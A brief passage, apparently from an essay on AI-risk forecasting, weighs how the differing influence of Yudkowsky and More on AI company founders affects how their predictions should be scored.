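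The critics also differed in their influence. Yudkowsky has the closest known ties to the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI, so the absence of a halt is somewhat weaker evidence in his favor than if nobody had listened to him. No known document connects More's essay with the founding of any AI company, so his estimate of "practically zero" needs hardly any discount for influence.
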